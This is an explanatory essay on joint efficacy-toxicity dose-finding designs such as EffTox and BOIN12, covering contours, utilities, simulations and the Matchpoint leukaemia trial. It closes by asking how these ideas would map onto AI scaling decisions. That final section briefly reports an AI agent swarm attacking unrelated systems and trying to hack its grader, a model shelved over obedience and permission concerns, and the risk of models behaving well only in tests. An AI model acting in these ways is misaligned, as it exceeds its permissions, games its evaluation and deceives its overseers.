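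The first contour went through 50% response with no toxicity, 70% response with 10% toxicity, and 100% response with 30% toxicity. It was too flat, allowing at most 20 more toxicities per hundred patients when response rose from 70% to 100%. In simulations, the design failed to move to higher doses even when they worked better and had acceptable toxicity. The statisticians changed the last two points to 70% response with 25% toxicity and 100% response with 65% toxicity, which allowed up to 40 more toxicities for the same 30 extra responses.

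In one of the tutorial's scenarios, correcting the contour reverses the ranking of two doses. Dose 4 has an 80% response rate and 20% toxicity, and dose 5 has 90% and 30%. With the original three points, Cook's formula gives scores of −0.14 and −0.26, which makes dose 5 clearly worse. With the corrected contour, the scores are 0.28 and 0.33, so dose 5 is slightly better.

Those figures use the true rates. During a trial the investigators have only estimates, and an estimate for an untried dose can easily be too pessimistic. If a flat contour then keeps the trial at a lower dose, nobody receives the higher one, so the investigators get no direct results to correct the mistake.

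According to Brock and colleagues, the early EffTox papers missed this problem, and the example in the 2004 paper used contours prone to it. Brock and colleagues also tried steeper contours for Matchpoint, but found no improvement in the scenarios they simulated. Their contour was already steep up to a 70% response rate, which was about as high as they thought plausible.

The tutorial says statisticians "must adjust the contour as needed" and then explain the change to the physician. Thall went further, advising Brock and colleagues to choose three points that make a reasonably steep contour instead of trying to get equally desirable points from clinicians.

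The contour began as a record of the physician's values, but it has partly become a setting that the statistician tunes until the simulated trials go well. EffTox uses the same score to explore doses during the trial and to recommend one at the end, so a statistician who steepens the contour to encourage exploration also makes the final recommendation more tolerant of toxicity. In the prostate trial, the highest toxicity rate acceptable if response were certain rose from 30% to 65%.

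Still, the physician's first answers may not reflect what the physician wants. The Leeds team had the same trouble, with simulated trials getting stuck at low doses when one of the top two was best. They then asked the clinicians to compare pairs of points on the same contour, within the range that the trial would allow. The clinicians should have been indifferent, but they strongly preferred the points with more response and more toxicity. On the Leeds contours, for example, 70% response with 30% toxicity is as good as 90% with 37%. A doctor would understandably prefer the second, since 20 more patients in every hundred would respond and only seven more would have toxicity. In this case a steeper contour would have been closer to the clinicians' preferences as well as better for the simulations. Clinicians' comparisons of realistic doses seem a sounder reason for moving the contour than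 simulations alone.

### Scoring what happens to one patient

Another approach, which Thall presented alongside the contour method in his 2012 review, is to score each outcome a single patient could have. Response without toxicity gets 1 and toxicity without response gets 0. Clinicians choose numbers in between for a patient who has both and a patient who has neither. These scores are called outcome utilities, and a dose's score is the average utility its patients can expect. Hall and colleagues cite reports that clinicians find such numbers easy to understand.

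For their example, Hall and colleagues used values that other researchers had suggested would suit many trials: 0.5 for both events and 0.3 for neither. Suppose that response and toxicity are independent. At dose B, 49% of patients then have a response only, 21% have both, 21% have neither and 9% have toxicity only. The score is:

0.49 × 1 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.66

The table compares this method with the contour. The last column uses the lower values that Hall and colleagues chose for most of their simulations, 0.25 when both events occur and 0.15 when neither does.

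| Dose | Response | Toxicity | Contour desirability | Utility (0.5 and 0.3) | Utility (0.25 and 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| C | 75% | 45% | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful. B ranks first in every column. A ranks above C on the contour, but that order is narrowly reversed with the first set of utilities.

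The two methods weigh toxicity against response differently. Moving from A to C adds 25 responses and 35 toxicities per hundred patients, or 1.4 toxicities for each response. With utilities of 0.5 and 0.3, one more response makes up for about 1.7 toxicities at A and 1.4 at C, so the trade-off hardly changes and the move is just worth making. On the contour, one more response makes up for about five toxicities at A but only 0.3 at C, because an added toxicity counts for little when toxicity is rare and for a great deal as its rate approaches 50%.

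The reversal also depends on how a team scores the outcomes, which can matter as much as whether it uses utilities or a contour. With utilities of 0.25 and 0.15, A is ahead of C, as it is on the contour.

Outcome utilities also account for whether toxicity falls on patients who respond. Two drugs could each have a 50% response rate and a 50% toxicity rate, with all the toxicity falling on responders for the first drug and on non-responders for the second. With utilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the first drug scores 0.40 and the second 0.50, because half of the second drug's patients respond without toxicity. The contour method gives both drugs the same score because it uses only the two overall rates. EffTox also estimates how often response and toxicity occur together, but this affects desirability only through the estimates of those rates.

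The Leeds clinicians also rejected the outcome utilities. With utilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a dose with 70% response and 45% toxicity is as good as one with 90% response and 70% toxicity. When Hall and colleagues asked about points like these, with toxicity above the trial's 40% limit, the clinicians strongly preferred the less toxic ones. Their answers may have been reasonable for the few cases they considered, but neither method could extend them sensibly to the whole graph.

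### Population rates or one patient's prospects

Hall and colleagues' more basic objection is that the contour only ranks doses. B's score of 0.25 and A's score of 0.15 show that B is better, but not by how much. A ranking would be enough if the rates were known, but when one dose is much more uncertain than another, the choice also depends on how much a gain is worth compared with a loss.

The standard solution comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who measured the strength of preferences by asking about gambles. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Hall and colleagues suggest asking a clinician what guaranteed response rate would be as good as a 50–50 gamble between a treatment with a 40% rate and one with a 60% rate. A clinician who answers 50% is neutral about risk, while one who answers 47% is cautious and would give up three percentage points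 to avoid the gamble.

Outcome utilities do not allow that caution. If toxicity stays the same and is independent of response, a guaranteed 75% response rate scores the same as an even chance of a 50% or 100% rate, whatever utilities the clinicians choose. Hall and colleagues see this as a defect.

Ignoring uncertainty about a drug's response rate is hard to see as a defect from one patient's point of view. A patient with an even chance of getting a drug that works half the time or one that always works has a 75% chance of responding. For a patient who cares only about their own outcome, this is the same as getting a drug known to work 75% of the time. Caution about the gamble makes sense only for someone who cares about the response rate across a whole group. Hall and colleagues take that view because each choice of dose affects at least a cohort, and the final choice affects all the patients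 who take the drug later.

The same reasoning creates a problem for a curved contour. On the Leeds contour, 40% response with no toxicity and 100% response with 50% toxicity both score zero. If a coin toss decides which of these treatments a patient gets, the patient has a 70% chance of response and a 25% chance of toxicity, and a dose with those rates scores 0.32. But a patient who is indifferent between two treatments cannot gain by tossing a coin to choose between them. So a curved contour cannot describe what one patient should want, at least if that patient cares only about their own outcome.

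A straight contour avoids the problem. It is equivalent to a set of outcome utilities in which the values for "both" and "neither" add up to 1. A straight line between the two Leeds extremes is equivalent to assigning a utility of about 0.45 to a patient with both events and 0.55 to a patient with neither.

The curve may be reasonable as a judgement about groups. A doctor responsible for a whole ward might think that going from 40% to 50% toxicity is worse than going from 0% to 10%, for instance because the ward can only care for so many very sick people at once. The contour is also practical, because physicians can see it and it uses the same rates they read in trial reports. At the end of a trial, investigators need only a ranking of the doses to recommend one, provided the estimates are good enough by then.

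Hall and colleagues' scoring function also applies to group rates. In their simulations, its reference levels are 50% response and 35% toxicity. A loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size, and each further gain adds less. With these settings, doses A, B and C score about 0.69, 0.75 and 0.59, so they rank in the same order as on the contour.

They compared this function with outcome utilities of 0.25 and 0.15 in ten scenarios, simulating 2,000 trials of up to 45 patients for each. Both designs used the same limits on individual doses. In the scenario with the largest difference, the new function picked the best dose in 55% of trials, while the outcome utilities did so in 29%. In another, where response barely changed with dose, the outcome utilities picked the best dose more often, in 39% of trials compared with 31%. Most of the other differences were smaller.

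The 55% figure probably overstates the advantage. In that scenario, the best dose had an outcome utility of 0.65 and the next dose up had 0.64. The design with outcome utilities usually chose the higher dose, which was almost as good by that measure. Hall and colleagues also found that replacing the outcome utilities with a matching EffTox contour made little difference to the results. They chose the new function's settings themselves and say they still need to try their questions about gambles in practice. The clinicians' objections are good evidence against the particular contours and utilities they were shown, but the simulations are weaker evidence that the new function is better.

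### Whose preferences count?

In the stroke, transplant, leukaemia and Matchpoint trials, doctors decided how much toxicity a response was worth, though the patients would experience the toxicity. Each trial also applies one contour to all its patients, but patients with the same disease may weigh response against toxicity differently.

Outcome utilities show how much this could matter. Dose B wins by every method in the table, but two patients with different priorities could each prefer another dose. A patient with a fast-growing cancer who wants a response above almost all else might assign a utility of 0.9 to having both events and 0.1 to having neither. Dose C is best for this patient, scoring 0.73 against 0.70 for B and 0.54 for A. A patient who feels well and dreads the side effects might assign 0.3 to both and 0.7 to neither, which makes A best at 0.78 and C worst at 0.61.

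*Evaluation of Therapeutic Strategies* describes a way to use each patient's own trade-off. The patient states the lowest efficacy they would accept at each level of toxicity, and these answers form a personal contour. A doctor can then compare the contour with trial data to find the doses at which the drug's efficacy exceeds the patient's minimum. The study tested the calculation only on seven hypothetical drugs and ten hypothetical preference curves, so it doesn't show how far real patients would disagree with their doctors.

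A personal contour would be most useful after a trial has estimated the rates at several doses, when a doctor is choosing among them for one patient. During the trial, the investigators have to pick a single dose for the next cohort, so they need a common standard. They could ask patients with the disease to help set it. A patient who dislikes the result can refuse to join the trial, but most people exposed to the risks of a new AI model would have no such choice.

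## Do joint designs find better doses?

Statisticians test joint designs on simulated patients, because even a finished trial doesn't reveal the true response and toxicity rates at every dose. They assume true rates for each dose, simulate the trial thousands of times, and count how often the design recommends the best dose. Most of the evidence for joint designs comes from these simulations, so it depends on which rates the statisticians assume.

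### The stroke and transplant simulations

Thall and Cook simulated the stroke trial 5,000 times in each of six scenarios, with five doses and up to 72 patients in cohorts of three. They compared Thall and Russell's 1998 rule with two versions of the trade-off rule. One version kept the 1998 probability model, so comparing it with the 1998 rule shows the effect of changing only the rule. The other used the more flexible four-parameter model.

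| Scenario | Best decision | 1998 rule, 1998 model | Trade-off rule, 1998 model | Trade-off rule, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rises from 5% to 80%, toxicity stays at 5% or less | Dose 5 | 9.0% | 74.2% | 92.8% |
| Response is about 60% at every dose, toxicity rises to 32% | Doses 1 to 3, nearly tied | 84.0% | 83.7% | 82.5% |
| Response rises to 74%, toxicity jumps to 20% at dose 5 | Dose 4 | 53.8% | 71.6% | 49.4% |
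| Response rises from 52% to 86%, toxicity stays at 3% or less | Dose 5 | 0.0% | 53.7% | 94.0% |
| Every dose is too toxic | Stop | 94.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| Every dose is too toxic or too weak | Stop | 78.7% | 85.2% | 86.9% |

EffTox does far better than the 1998 rule when the higher doses are safe and much more effective than the lower ones. In the first scenario, an average of 52 patients received the best dose under the trade-off rule with the flexible model, compared with 15 under the 1998 rule. The 1998 rule also ended about a third of its trials in that scenario without recommending a dose.

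The flexible model does worse when toxicity jumps at the top dose. It chose that dose in 15.7% of trials, although its 20% toxicity rate is twice the trial's limit. The simpler model chose it in 6.5%. Thall and Cook were surprised, so they made up 70 patients whose outcomes matched the scenario's rates as closely as possible and fitted both models to them. The data favoured the simpler model by 50 to 1, so the invented rates happened to suit it. Investigators planning a real trial don't know which scenario they are in. The flexible model does 22 percentage points worse in this scenario, but 19 and 40 points better in the two where the highest dose is best.

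In the scenario with near-equal response rates, the lowest dose has the highest desirability, but the flexible model selects it in only 0.1% of trials. This matters little, because the model usually selects dose 3, which has 60% response and 6% toxicity, compared with 57% and 1% at the lowest dose. The 17% of trials that end with a recommendation for dose 4 or 5 are a bigger worry, because toxicity at those doses is 20% and 32% and response is hardly better.

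Thall and Cook also simulated the graft-versus-host disease trial, which had four doses and at most 36 patients. In one scenario every dose was too toxic, with rates from 50% to 87%, and the trial correctly stopped without choosing a dose 94.5% of the time. It treated 17.4 patients on average, and at the scenario's rates about 11 of them would have died or had an infection that antibiotics could not resolve. The trial stops reliably, but when a design drops a dose only once it is very probably too toxic, many patients are injured first.

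Thall and Cook report that the design made a correct decision at least 94% of the time in all six transplant scenarios. That is true only if doses with 42% and 45% toxicity count as acceptable, although the trial's stated maximum was 40%. Under a strict 40% limit, the rate falls to about 87% in one scenario and 73% in another.

### What a toxicity-only trial would have chosen

Two of the transplant scenarios have the same toxicity rates, but response rises with dose in one and falls in the other. The 3+3 algorithm uses only toxicity, so its chance of choosing any given dose is the same in both scenarios. The table compares those chances with Thall and Cook's results for EffTox.

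| Dose (mg/m²) | Toxicity | Response, rising | Response, falling | Chosen by 3+3 in either scenario | Chosen by EffTox, rising | Chosen by EffTox, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 2% | 80% | 9% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 28% | 50% | 18% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 50% | 28% | 23% | 13.6% | 2.1% |
| 1.00 | 22% | 80% | 2% | 47% | 86.0% | 0.4% |
| None | | | | 3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

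When response falls with dose, the 3+3 algorithm most often chooses a dose that works for 2% of patients. The continual reassessment method would do no better, because with a target toxicity rate of 25% and exact toxicity rates to work from, it would choose the top dose in both scenarios. A phase II trial would then probably show that the drug hardly worked at that dose, and its developers might abandon it without learning that the lowest dose helps 80% of patients.

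The comparison is less fair when response rises with dose, because the 3+3 algorithm would enrol about 14 patients on average, while EffTox used all 36. Some of the gap between 47% and 86% therefore comes from having more data. A longer toxicity-only trial could narrow that gap, but it would not solve the problem when response falls with dose, because toxicity data can't show that fall.

Few drugs lose nearly all their effect when the dose is quadrupled. More commonly, response levels off, and the error from a toxicity-only trial is then smaller. How much a joint design improves the choice of dose therefore depends on how often response stops rising before toxicity becomes unacceptable, and that frequency cannot be estimated from simulations.

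### Do the scenarios favour EffTox?

Thall and Cook chose the six stroke scenarios to represent a larger set they had examined. They mainly compared EffTox with a rule that Thall had helped create, and they already knew that this rule tended to stay at low doses when higher ones were safe and more effective. EffTox's two largest gains come from scenarios of that kind. But they also published the scenario in which their preferred model performed worse than both alternatives, which they could easily have left out.

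They also judged every design by EffTox's own standard, which defines the best dose as the one with the highest score on the physician's contour. The 1998 rule instead picks the dose most likely to beat a minimum response rate. The difference hardly matters in the first stroke scenario, where almost anyone would take 80% response with 5% toxicity over 60% with 4%. It matters more in the scenario where toxicity jumps at the top dose. There, a cautious doctor could reasonably prefer dose 3, with 60% response and 4% toxicity, to dose 4, with 68% response and 6% toxicity.

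Thall and Cook say they tried many other models and algorithms, and that none worked better. If they chose their design by its results in these same scenarios, it would probably do a little worse in others than the published figures suggest.

The transplant results also depend heavily on the main simulations' assumption that response and toxicity occur independently. Thall and Cook relaxed this assumption in the scenario with rising response, making patients with toxicity more or less likely than others to respond without changing the overall rates at any dose.

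| Response among patients with toxicity at 0.50 mg/m² (28% of all patients respond) | Chose 0.75 mg/m² | Chose 1.00 mg/m², the best dose |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 64.0% | 35.6% |
| 21% | 69.4% | 30.4% |
| 28% (independent) | 13.6% | 86.0% |
| 35% | 40.4% | 41.1% |
| 42% | 82.0% | 15.8% |

Even a moderate association at least halves the success rate. Thall and Cook call this effect desirable, because an association in either direction makes every dose harder to accept, and the trial is supposed to control toxicity while achieving a minimum response rate. That defence is hard to accept in this scenario, because the top dose still has 80% response and 22% toxicity, well within both limits, and most of the trials that miss it recommend a dose with 50% response instead. The drop is also surprisingly large for a model with a parameter meant to represent this association.

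### Testing Matchpoint before it opened

Brock and colleagues, who did not invent EffTox, ran their simulations to prepare for a real trial, Matchpoint. It enrolled people with chronic myeloid leukaemia in blast phase, when the disease turns acute and patients typically live for 6.5 to 11 months. The investigators added ponatinib to FLAG-IDA, an intensive chemotherapy combination, at four doses ranging from 7.5 mg a day (given as 15 mg every second day) to 45 mg a day. They thought they could recruit at most 30 patients in a reasonable time because the condition is rare.

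| Scenario | Best decision | Chosen by EffTox with 30 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Response and toxicity rise much as the clinicians expected | 45 mg | 76% |
| Both rise, and more than half of patients have toxicity at 30 mg | 15 mg | 60% |
| Response levels off at 30 mg | 30 mg | 73% |
| Toxicity is 20% at every dose, response keeps rising | 45 mg | 50% |
| No dose works well enough | Stop | 51% |
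| Every dose is too toxic and too weak | Stop | 91% |

The design makes the best decision in 67% of simulated trials on average. That is a useful success rate for 30 patients, but well below the best figures from 2004. When even the best dose helps only 25% of patients, below the trial's minimum of 45%, almost half of the simulated trials still recommend a dose.

The average patient can also fare worse than the final recommendation suggests. In the scenario where 15 mg is the best dose, about 17 patients receive 30 mg and only 12 receive 15 mg. The trial starts at 30 mg, which causes toxicity in 55% of patients in this scenario, and moves down too slowly to spare most patients that dose.

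Doubling the trial to 60 patients would raise the success rate from 60% to 80% in that scenario, and from 51% to 78% when no dose works. Stricter admissibility cutoffs would raise the chance of stopping a trial of a weak drug by about 30 percentage points, but they would also end slightly more trials in which a good dose existed.

Brock and colleagues also varied the strength of the prior. In the scenario closest to the clinicians' expectations, the design chose 45 mg in 63% of trials with a prior equivalent to half a patient's data, and in 76% with one equivalent to 1.3 patients' data. The stronger prior also helped slightly when response levelled off at 30 mg, even though the clinicians had not expected this. Both priors were weak, so these results don't show that a strong one would be safe.

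Even in a simpler trial, a bad prior can make a design less accurate. *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design* (Hinsley, 2019) compared the 3+3 algorithm with the continual reassessment method in trials with three doses and at most 18 patients. Across six scenarios, the 3+3 algorithm found the correct maximum tolerated dose 45.7% of the time on average. The continual reassessment method averaged between 36.1% and 49.3%, depending on the prior and cohort size. With one prior, it found the correct dose in 81% of trials in its best scenario and under 10% in its worst. EffTox has more parameters, so its users have at least as much reason to check how it performs when their expectations are wrong.

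### Dose-transition pathways

To show doctors what the design will do with the next three patients, Brock and colleagues relied on their lists of the recommended dose for every possible set of outcomes, which they call dose-transition pathways. Doctors can't work this out from the design's average performance over thousands of trials. One cohort of three patients has 20 possible sets of outcomes, two cohorts have 400 and three cohorts have 8,000.

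Suppose the first three patients at 30 mg all have toxicity and none responds. The next cohort gets 15 mg. Of its 20 possible outcomes, 16 send the trial down to 7.5 mg, three stop it, and one sends it back to 30 mg. The trial moves down even if all three patients respond to 15 mg without toxicity, though most doctors would then want to stay at that dose. With three responses at 15 mg and none at 30 mg, the model presumably estimates that the response rate falls as the dose rises, so 7.5 mg may be better still.

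Investigators can catch such recommendations in advance this way, but Brock and colleagues warn against adjusting the settings until every pathway matches what the clinicians would have done anyway, because the model would then serve no purpose.

The pathways also helped when results were late. Some Matchpoint patients were too ill for the doctors to assess their response on time. In the example above, one response in the 15 mg cohort makes 7.5 mg the next dose, whatever happens to the other two patients, so the investigators could treat the next cohort without waiting. They would still need the missing results before choosing the dose after that, because EffTox uses every patient's outcome in every decision.

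### Dose ambivalence

EffTox can recommend different doses when it is run repeatedly on the same outcomes, which Brock and colleagues call dose ambivalence. This happens when two doses have nearly equal scores or when one dose is close to the cutoff for admissibility. They found it in both the official software and their own program, which used a different approximation method, so a fault in one program does not explain it.

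The problem mostly affects early decisions. After three patients, the plausible scores for 30 mg and 45 mg can overlap almost completely. In an example with 15 patients, the scores for the two doses have separated, and repeated runs almost always give the same result.

The Matchpoint investigators took disagreements to the steering committee with plots of the plausible scores. This seems better than accepting whichever answer came first, but it means that people made some of the closest decisions. A less honest team could also choose the dose itself, by rerunning the program until it produced the one they preferred. Running it a fixed number of times and recording every result would make that harder.

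### What happened to the patients

Copland, Slade and colleagues (2022) reported Matchpoint's results in *Ponatinib with fludarabine, cytarabine, idarubicin, and granulocyte colony-stimulating factor chemotherapy*. Eight British centres enrolled 17 patients between March 2015 and April 2018. The investigators had planned to enrol 30 and extended recruitment by almost eleven months, according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, *Management of Transformed Chronic myeloid leukaemia* (2014). The simulated success rates therefore describe a considerably larger trial than the one that took place.

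The investigators could assess 16 patients for both outcomes. Eleven (69%) returned to the chronic phase of the disease after one cycle of treatment, and four (25%) had a dose-limiting toxicity. One of the four had heart muscle disease and signs of liver injury, and another had a clot in a vein that drains the brain. The other two had abnormal blood tests. The recommended dose under EffTox was 30 mg a day.

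Three of the 17 patients died from effects of the treatment. Copland and colleagues judge this no more than one would expect among such ill people on intensive chemotherapy. The trial had no comparison group, so their judgement rests on experience from other trials.

Both rates met the trial's limits of at least 45% response and at most 40% toxicity, but 16 patients are too few to estimate either rate precisely. Even if all of them had taken 30 mg, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 41% to 89% for response and from 7% to 52% for toxicity, so the true toxicity rate could be above the limit.

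The response limit was also easier to meet than it looks. The clinicians based it partly on earlier studies in which chemotherapy produced complete cytogenetic responses, meaning that tests no longer found the leukaemia's abnormal chromosome, in 20% to 40% of patients. Matchpoint's definition of response included much smaller improvements, such as a recovery in blood counts. The registry entry lists complete cytogenetic response as the main measure of efficacy, and AJMC's *Ponatinib, High-Dose Chemo Combo Likely to Benefit High-risk BP-CML* (2022) reports that eight patients, about half, achieved it, while 69% met the looser definition. EffTox uses the investigators' definitions of response and toxicity, so a looser definition of response makes every dose look better.

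Copland and colleagues call EffTox a model for studying treatments in very rare cancers. The Matchpoint trial shows that several hospitals can use the design with very sick patients and get a usable dose from a small trial. But Matchpoint ended at its starting dose, and nobody ran a toxicity-only trial for comparison, so it doesn't show that EffTox found a better dose than a toxicity-only design would have.

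### Waiting for a response

The investigators monitored each Matchpoint patient for response or toxicity for eight weeks. If they waited for full results before starting each new cohort, ten cohorts would take at least 80 weeks, even with no recruitment delays. The stroke trial needed only 48 hours per patient, so its 24 cohorts could in principle finish in seven weeks. If a response took six months to appear, ten cohorts would take five years. Brock and colleagues say they could use EffTox only because both outcomes appeared over a similar period.

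One solution is to measure something that changes sooner. Jaki and colleagues note that, for targeted drugs, researchers have proposed measuring the amount of drug in the blood or how fully the drug blocks its target in tumour tissue. Results from such a biomarker may be available in days. But a drug can block its target completely without shrinking the tumour, so the dose with the best biomarker result may be a poor choice for patients.

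A tumour response is itself a stand-in for living longer or better. In Matchpoint the link was fairly direct, because patients needed to return to the chronic phase before a stem cell transplant, which offered the main hope of long survival. AJMC reports that 58% of the twelve patients who had a transplant were alive after a median of three years, while median survival for the whole group was 12 months. But toxicity could leave some patients too weak for a transplant or kill them later, so the dose that returns the most patients to the chronic phase may not be the one that keeps the most alive, and a trial of 17 people is too small to show whether the two doses differ.

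Another solution is to use incomplete results. If a patient has gone six of the eight weeks without toxicity, the simplest method counts them as three-quarters of a patient without toxicity. Late Onset EffTox, which Brock and colleagues mention but did not use, predicts the missing outcomes from the data so far. *TITE-STEIN* (2025) introduces a design that allows for late toxicity and response and checks whether the selected dose is good enough before recommending it.

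All of these methods need an assumption about when events happen. If toxicity usually appears in the last week of follow-up, six weeks without toxicity are much weaker evidence of safety than the three-quarters weighting implies, and the trial may raise the dose too soon.

### Simpler joint designs

Some newer designs, such as BOIN12, still trade efficacy against toxicity but drop EffTox's curves. BOIN12 is one of the Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) designs. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes these as generally simple to run and as performing well compared with other designs. BOIN12 scores each dose by the average outcome utility of the patients who received it, so it needs no six-parameter model and investigators can prepare a table of decisions before the trial.

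*Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* describes the rules of BOIN12. As in EffTox, investigators exclude a dose once there is enough evidence that it is too toxic or not effective enough. They give the next cohort the admissible dose with the highest estimated utility. At the end of the trial, they recommend the dose with the highest estimated utility among those no higher than the estimated maximum tolerated dose. BOIN12 therefore keeps the conventional limit on toxicity and uses the trade-off between efficacy and toxicity to choose a dose within that limit.

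This design can also abandon an effective dose too early. If a dose truly works for 60% of patients, there is about a one-in-sixteen chance that none of the first three responds. The dose then looks poor, later cohorts get other doses, and the investigators may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. EffTox's curves can sometimes prevent this by using results from neighbouring doses, but they can also mislead when they have the wrong shape.

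A joint design can also avoid trading efficacy against toxicity. The method in *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes* extends the continual reassessment method by looking for the most effective dose whose toxicity is acceptable. Before the trial, investigators write down several possible response curves, such as one that peaks and one that levels off, and the data show which fits best. Choosing sensible curves is therefore part of calibrating the prior. Investigators don't have to agree on how many toxicities a response is worth, but the method ignores differences in toxicity below the limit. If one acceptable dose had a 45% response rate and a 10% toxicity rate, and another had rates of 48% and 28%, the method would aim for the second.

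None of these designs gives investigators much data on any single dose. One remedy is to find a few promising doses in a first stage and compare them in a second. *A Comparative Evaluation of Bayesian Model-Assisted Two-Stage Designs* (2025) simulated fifteen designs of this kind, combining five first stages with three second stages. Three of the first stages chose doses by toxicity alone. The study recommended TITE-BOIN12, a version of BOIN12 for late outcomes, followed by a second stage called TOP. This gives some support for using response from the start. The comparison did not include EffTox, and the patients were again simulated.

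### How often do trials use them?

Most investigators still use simpler methods. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) examined 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs from the previous decade. Of these, 49% used the 3+3 algorithm, 42% used accelerated titration, which raises the dose faster at the beginning, and 7% used a modified continual reassessment method. None of these methods uses tumour responses to choose the dose, even though toxicity is least likely to be a good guide to benefit for targeted drugs.

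EffTox was used even less often. In October 2016 Brock and colleagues searched PubMed for articles that cited the 2004 paper and found 54. Thirty-six were about statistical methods, mostly extensions and alternatives, and 14 were reviews. Only three reported or planned a trial that used EffTox, and two of those had first authors at MD Anderson, where Thall and Cook developed it. There were probably more trials, since the search would have missed any that were unpublished or didn't cite the paper. But statisticians had clearly written about the design far more often than doctors had used it. In 2023 Jaki and colleagues still described uptake of combined phase I/II designs as slow, and Matchpoint as one of the few published trials to use both outcomes with a Bayesian model.

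Part of the reluctance applies to model-based designs in general. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* also calls uptake of that method "incredibly slow", and attributes this mainly to a lack of practical knowledge among clinicians and statisticians. Rule-based methods are easy to explain, and *crm12comb*, a paper on software for newer designs, adds that they expose few patients to dose-limiting toxicity. A hospital ethics committee may care more about that than about the chance of finding a slightly better dose.

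Joint designs add their own difficulties. *Practical implementation of an adaptive phase I/II design in chronic myeloid leukaemia* (Khan, Yap and colleagues, 2013) describes preparing a British trial that appears to be Matchpoint. The team had to overcome clinicians' preconceptions, get the clinicians to agree on a contour, and explain the design to funding committees. Free software made the work possible for Brock and colleagues, but they could not change its rule against skipping untried doses when lowering the dose, and eventually wrote their own program.

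Investigators can see this extra work before the trial begins. The benefit is much harder to see because it is mainly avoiding a bad dose that another design might have chosen, and nobody repeats the trial with the other design to check.

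## What would count as dose, efficacy and toxicity in AI scaling?

To run EffTox, investigators must be able to set the dose and see whether patients respond or suffer toxicity soon enough to guide the next choice of dose. To judge a scaling step in the same way, an AI developer would need counterparts to dose, response and toxicity that meet the same conditions. Nobody appears to have published such an attempt, so the matches in the table are only analogies.

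| In a drug trial | Candidates in AI scaling | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Training compute, measured capability, or permission to do AI research | Compute predicts effects poorly, developers learn capability only after training, and permission affects how soon the next step comes |
| Patient | A user, a task or the whole world | Benefits reach people separately, but a catastrophe would reach everyone at once |
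| Toxicity | Incidents, failed evaluations or catastrophe | Incidents and failed evaluations are mostly warnings, and nobody can estimate a catastrophe rate by counting |
| Efficacy | Revenue, productivity or scientific results | The benefits that matter most may take years to appear |
| Return to a lower dose | Withdrawing a model | Someone may already have copied it |

### Compute, capability or permission

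Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, looks most like a dose because the developer chooses it in advance. But training methods improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year. A drug trial would be hard to interpret if a milligram of the drug grew stronger in the same way. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of that gain to extra compute and the rest to better methods, although the estimate for compute alone is too imprecise to rule out chance.

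The dose can also change after training. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI* that further training, or software that lets a model take many actions in a row, can change how dangerous the model is.

Measured capability reflects better methods, but a developer learns it only after training the model. It is therefore more like the amount of drug in a patient's blood, which doctors can measure but don't set directly. AI companies also already use capability as a stand-in for risk, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains. If one measurement serves as both dose and toxicity, a developer can't use it to learn how toxicity changes with dose.

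The third candidate for dose is permission, meaning which model may do AI research and how closely people supervise it. A company can decide this in advance and withdraw permission later. This fits Amodei's concern in September 2026, when he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. But unlike a cancer drug, a model that does AI research may make a stronger one available sooner. Permission still seems the best candidate for decisions about automated research, as long as the developer also measures capability.

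Lowering the dose is also harder in AI scaling. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it for another use. But when a developer decides not to release a model, the model still exists as a file that someone could steal.

### Counting warnings instead of harm

Failed evaluations are the closest match to dose-limiting toxicities, because testers can define a failure beforehand and see the result before release. By early October 2026, OpenAI had shelved its newest model after testing, because of concerns about whether it would obey users and stay within its permissions, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

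A patient with a dose-limiting toxicity has already been hurt, whereas a failed evaluation is evidence about harm that might happen elsewhere. That evidence can overstate or understate the risk. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may teach advanced models to behave well in tests but differently in use. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

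Incidents in real use avoid the artificial setting, but Ziosi and colleagues note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most frequent or severe ones. Severity is also hard to score. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which Amodei gives as one of his two reasons for slowing down, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so anyone who counts the incident as toxicity is scoring what might have happened. Amodei takes it seriously because a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

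### How many clean steps would show that the risk is low?

Drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can injure people, such as liver damage, and trials usually produce enough injuries for ordinary statistics to work. There is no such record for loss of control over AI. If it did happen, it might kill everyone, which would make it impossible to lower the dose afterwards.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence. Suppose each step has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the steps are independent. The chance that *n* steps in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

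(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

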